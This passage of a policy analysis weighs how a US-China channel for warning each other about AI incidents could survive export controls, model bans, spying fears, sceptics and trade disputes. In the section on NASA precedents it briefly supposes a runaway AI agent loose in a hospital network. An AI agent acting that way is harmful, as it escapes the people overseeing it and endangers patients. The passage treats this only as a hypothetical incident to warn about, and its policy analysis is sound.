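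China is now writing similar rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public, and that the commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among the aims of the controls. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A Chinese engineer who wanted to explain an agent's failure to foreign investigators would have to ask whether the explanation counted as an export, in addition to getting the legal clearances that any message already needs. The government could remove the export question by exempting incident reports in the final version.

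Both countries are also removing each other's models from sensitive places. A Homeland Security order told US civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The department disclosed the order in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, and that agencies can request exceptions. A government tester who wanted to reproduce an incident on an agency's computers might need an exception. Alibaba's staff would have the same difficulty with Claude, which their company has banned.

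The security case for such bans can be strong, but the timing of this one caused unnecessary confusion. The order dates from 24 July, two months before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reported that the US government had issued it just days before a Chinese internet conference in November. Brief advance notice to Beijing would have prevented that mistake, though the order would still have been unpopular.

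### Hacking charges and the fear of spying

In July 2026 Trump released intelligence meant to show that China and other adversaries had compromised American voter data. According to Harding, it included a claim, which Beijing denied, that China had obtained personal data on 220 million voters. China makes similar charges. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

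These charges affect an AI exchange because the people best able to interpret an indicator often work for organisations that also attack networks. The National Security Agency helped write the distillation advisory, and China's state security ministry can receive reports of software flaws. An American who asks whether Chinese hospitals have seen a certain file may want to help them or to learn how well they monitor their networks.

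Running the channel through civilian agencies, as some have proposed, would reduce this fear somewhat but not remove it, since either government could still pass messages to its spies. It is safer to assume that intelligence officers will read everything. The two governments could still share plenty, including the address of a criminal's server and instructions for repairing a flaw that already has a fix.

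The same suspicion extends to individual scientists. It can end scientific contacts quickly, as it did when the nuclear laboratory exchange collapsed in 1999, and scientists in both countries still have reason to worry. Harding describes the danger for Americans. Soon after the May 2026 summit, China detained Min Zin, an American researcher attending an academic conference at the Chinese government's invitation. The State Department later declared that China was wrongfully holding him. Meeting in third countries, as Xiao recommends, would reduce this danger more than a general promise of goodwill.

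Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that an incident mechanism does not require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. That is a reasonable argument for opening a channel, but it is less certain that anyone will use it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, raised that doubt in the same article and noted that the plan left out private companies.

### The American sceptics

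Harding's brief makes a serious case for caution. He advises officials to doubt that guardrails they can't enforce or verify will "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He wants them to judge summits by what China carries out, and points to promises from May that were already in trouble, including soybean purchases that were going slowly and a Boeing aircraft sale that was reportedly falling through. His strongest point, on stability, is that talks serve Beijing if Washington holds back its responses to keep them going while China continues its pressure.

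The argument about verification applies better to limits on AI than to warnings. Americans might be unable to verify a Chinese promise not to build a dangerous model, but if China warned them about a malicious server, their technical staff could check the address in minutes. Harding's argument about stability is harder to answer, because an administration proud of its AI Dialogue might protect it by delaying a justified sanction. The November chip rule suggests this has not happened so far. His test of implementation would also suit the incident channel, which had produced no visible results by early December.

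Members of Congress have focused on technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the chip rule by saying that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A politician who uses such language will find it hard to defend spending money on incident warnings, though Moolenaar was not discussing them.

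Congress could limit an exchange by restricting agency spending. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China unless NASA meets strict conditions, including certifying that the contact poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. Congress could put a similar condition on CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, whose staff would be used for the channel under some proposals.

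Despite the NASA ban, the two countries have still exchanged some safety messages. In early 2021 NASA obtained orbital data from China to keep the two countries' spacecraft from colliding at Mars. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said the Chinese space agency had for the first time warned NASA about a possible satellite collision and offered to move its own satellite. Days later the two governments were threatening each other with new trade restrictions. A collision warning is short, the recipient can check it, and both countries lose if nobody sends it. A warning about a runaway agent in a hospital network could have all these qualities, although an agent's behaviour reveals much more about its model than an orbit reveals about a spacecraft.

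### What Bessent calls the limits

Bessent, the American official in charge of the talks, said on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this above safety and job losses. In his November speech, he said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times.

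Some of the people most worried about AI safety hold a similar view. Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay that September but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

An official who shares Bessent's ranking will check whether each notification could help China catch up. A warning about a criminal gang would easily pass that test, but a report on an unreleased American model might not, even if the model had caused serious damage. Bessent's view therefore allows a modest exchange but makes the most important reports the hardest to send. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a first notification describes what a system is doing but not how its developer built it.

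### The Chinese sceptics

Chinese critics think Washington wants safety talks to preserve its lead. Asia Times quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who predicted in July 2026 that the talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He expected Washington to refuse any concession on chips, take political credit before the midterm elections and then return to containing China. He also accused it of promoting global AI rules that would leave other countries permanently behind. The same article cites a Global Times commentary, which argued that the United States had stopped expecting to defeat China outright and was trying to prolong its advantage.

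Events so far support Chen's forecast. The September texts contain no reporting threshold and no relief on chips, and the new chip rule came 13 days after the elections. Bessent's remarks also support it, since Chinese readers can see that he considers China's success the greater danger even as he offers to cooperate on safety. But American policy has moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would review some advanced chip exports to China case by case, as Global Times itself reported.

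Chen's argument is persuasive about rules that limit how strong a model may become, because those rules favour whoever is ahead. It is less persuasive about warnings, since China doesn't fall behind when its hospitals learn how to stop an attack. An exchange could still disadvantage China if its definitions made every Chinese open-weight release a reportable danger while treating American incidents as private company business. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to study the definitions closely and to publish some of their own. Xiao complains that Beijing has not set out a clear agenda for the talks, so Americans have shaped most of it.

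### Should AI stay on the trade track?

Several proposals would keep AI safety separate from trade disputes, but the two are currently handled together. In September, Bessent and He discussed both subjects at the same meeting, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Handling AI through the trade talks has two advantages. The first is that trade talks are more likely to survive a dispute. They were not among the talks Beijing stopped in August 2022, and when they break down, both economies suffer at once, so officials repair them quickly. In April 2025 each country raised its tariffs on the other above 100%, and their negotiators met in Geneva a month later. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths and Trump threatened to call off a meeting with Xi, but the two met before the end of the month. By comparison,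 the military talks that Beijing stopped in 2022 took 17 months or more to resume. The second advantage is that the trade track gives AI the attention of officials whom both presidents trust. The separate AI talks under Biden, run by diplomats and technology advisers, were held once.

The danger is that negotiators start trading AI warnings for concessions on other issues. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. The Treasury also leads the AI Dialogue, so Chinese negotiators who want the rule changed now face the same department that wants their help with incidents. They will probably link the two at some point. A dispute over the expiring tariff truce could also take up all the time set aside for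 AI.

Those risks justify dividing the work. Bessent and He could keep political control of the AI Dialogue, where their authority is useful, and leave the incident channel to duty officers who are permitted to send messages regardless of the state of the trade talks. The governments would need to set up the channel in a separate document. Both September statements describe the dialogue and the channel in the same short passage, so a government that suspended one would probably suspend both.

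Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for using a separate document. Russia's missile launch notices are covered by a separate agreement, and they continued after Russia suspended New START. But Russia had its own interest in preventing a mistaken nuclear alarm, so the precedent shows that separation can help when both governments want the messages. It offers little evidence about what happens when one government does not want them.

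### Which protections have evidence behind them

| Protection | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Reactor conversions and satellite warnings continued through bad years | Beijing suspended the drug and maritime talks, which were narrow too |
| Technical staff | The two disease control agencies have kept meeting by video | Washington let its health posts in Beijing lapse |
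| Regular dates | The maritime talks have met regularly since April 2024 | They also had a schedule before the 2022 suspension |
| Separation from trade talks | Russia kept its launch notices when it suspended a larger treaty | US-China trade talks have recovered faster than military ones |
| Unofficial back-up channels | Brookings and Tsinghua have kept their talks going since 2019 | Experts cannot send an official notification or order anyone to act |

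Narrow exchanges have the best record, but only where both countries would have lost something by stopping, as with reactor fuel and satellites. Beijing saw less to lose in ending the maritime talks, since it wanted American ships to leave. A designer should therefore ask what each government would miss in the first week of a suspension, because a narrower agenda will not save an exchange if one of them would miss nothing.

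Technical staff can keep a relationship going when ministers lose interest, but only if someone renews their posts. A budget covering several years would protect those posts from neglect, which ended much of the health partnership. A minister could still decide to end the relationship, and the staff could not overrule that decision.

Regular meeting dates protect an exchange less than their supporters suggest, but they are still worth having. A government that wants to punish its rival can cancel a scheduled meeting as easily as an unscheduled one, and the cancellation attracts more publicity. In ordinary years, though, a fixed date gives officials a deadline for their work, and outsiders can tell from a missed meeting that something is wrong. Because the promised November exchange on AI had no fixed date, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it took place.

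Unofficial talks have lasted longest, and in 2020 they helped the Pentagon learn what Chinese commanders feared. If official exchanges were suspended, experts could still explain public incident reports to one another or tell their governments that the other side's silence was political. They could do little more, because a Chinese professor can't disconnect a server and an American official might not believe a warning that came through a think tank. Chinese experts can also take part only as long as their government allows it.

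The two governments could also agree in writing that test messages and urgent notifications will continue for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, after either of them suspends the AI Dialogue, though they have not yet done so. Either could break that promise, but Beijing would have to break it openly. A duty officer in either capital who received a warning on the day of a Taiwan arms sale could also answer it without first checking whether that was still allowed.
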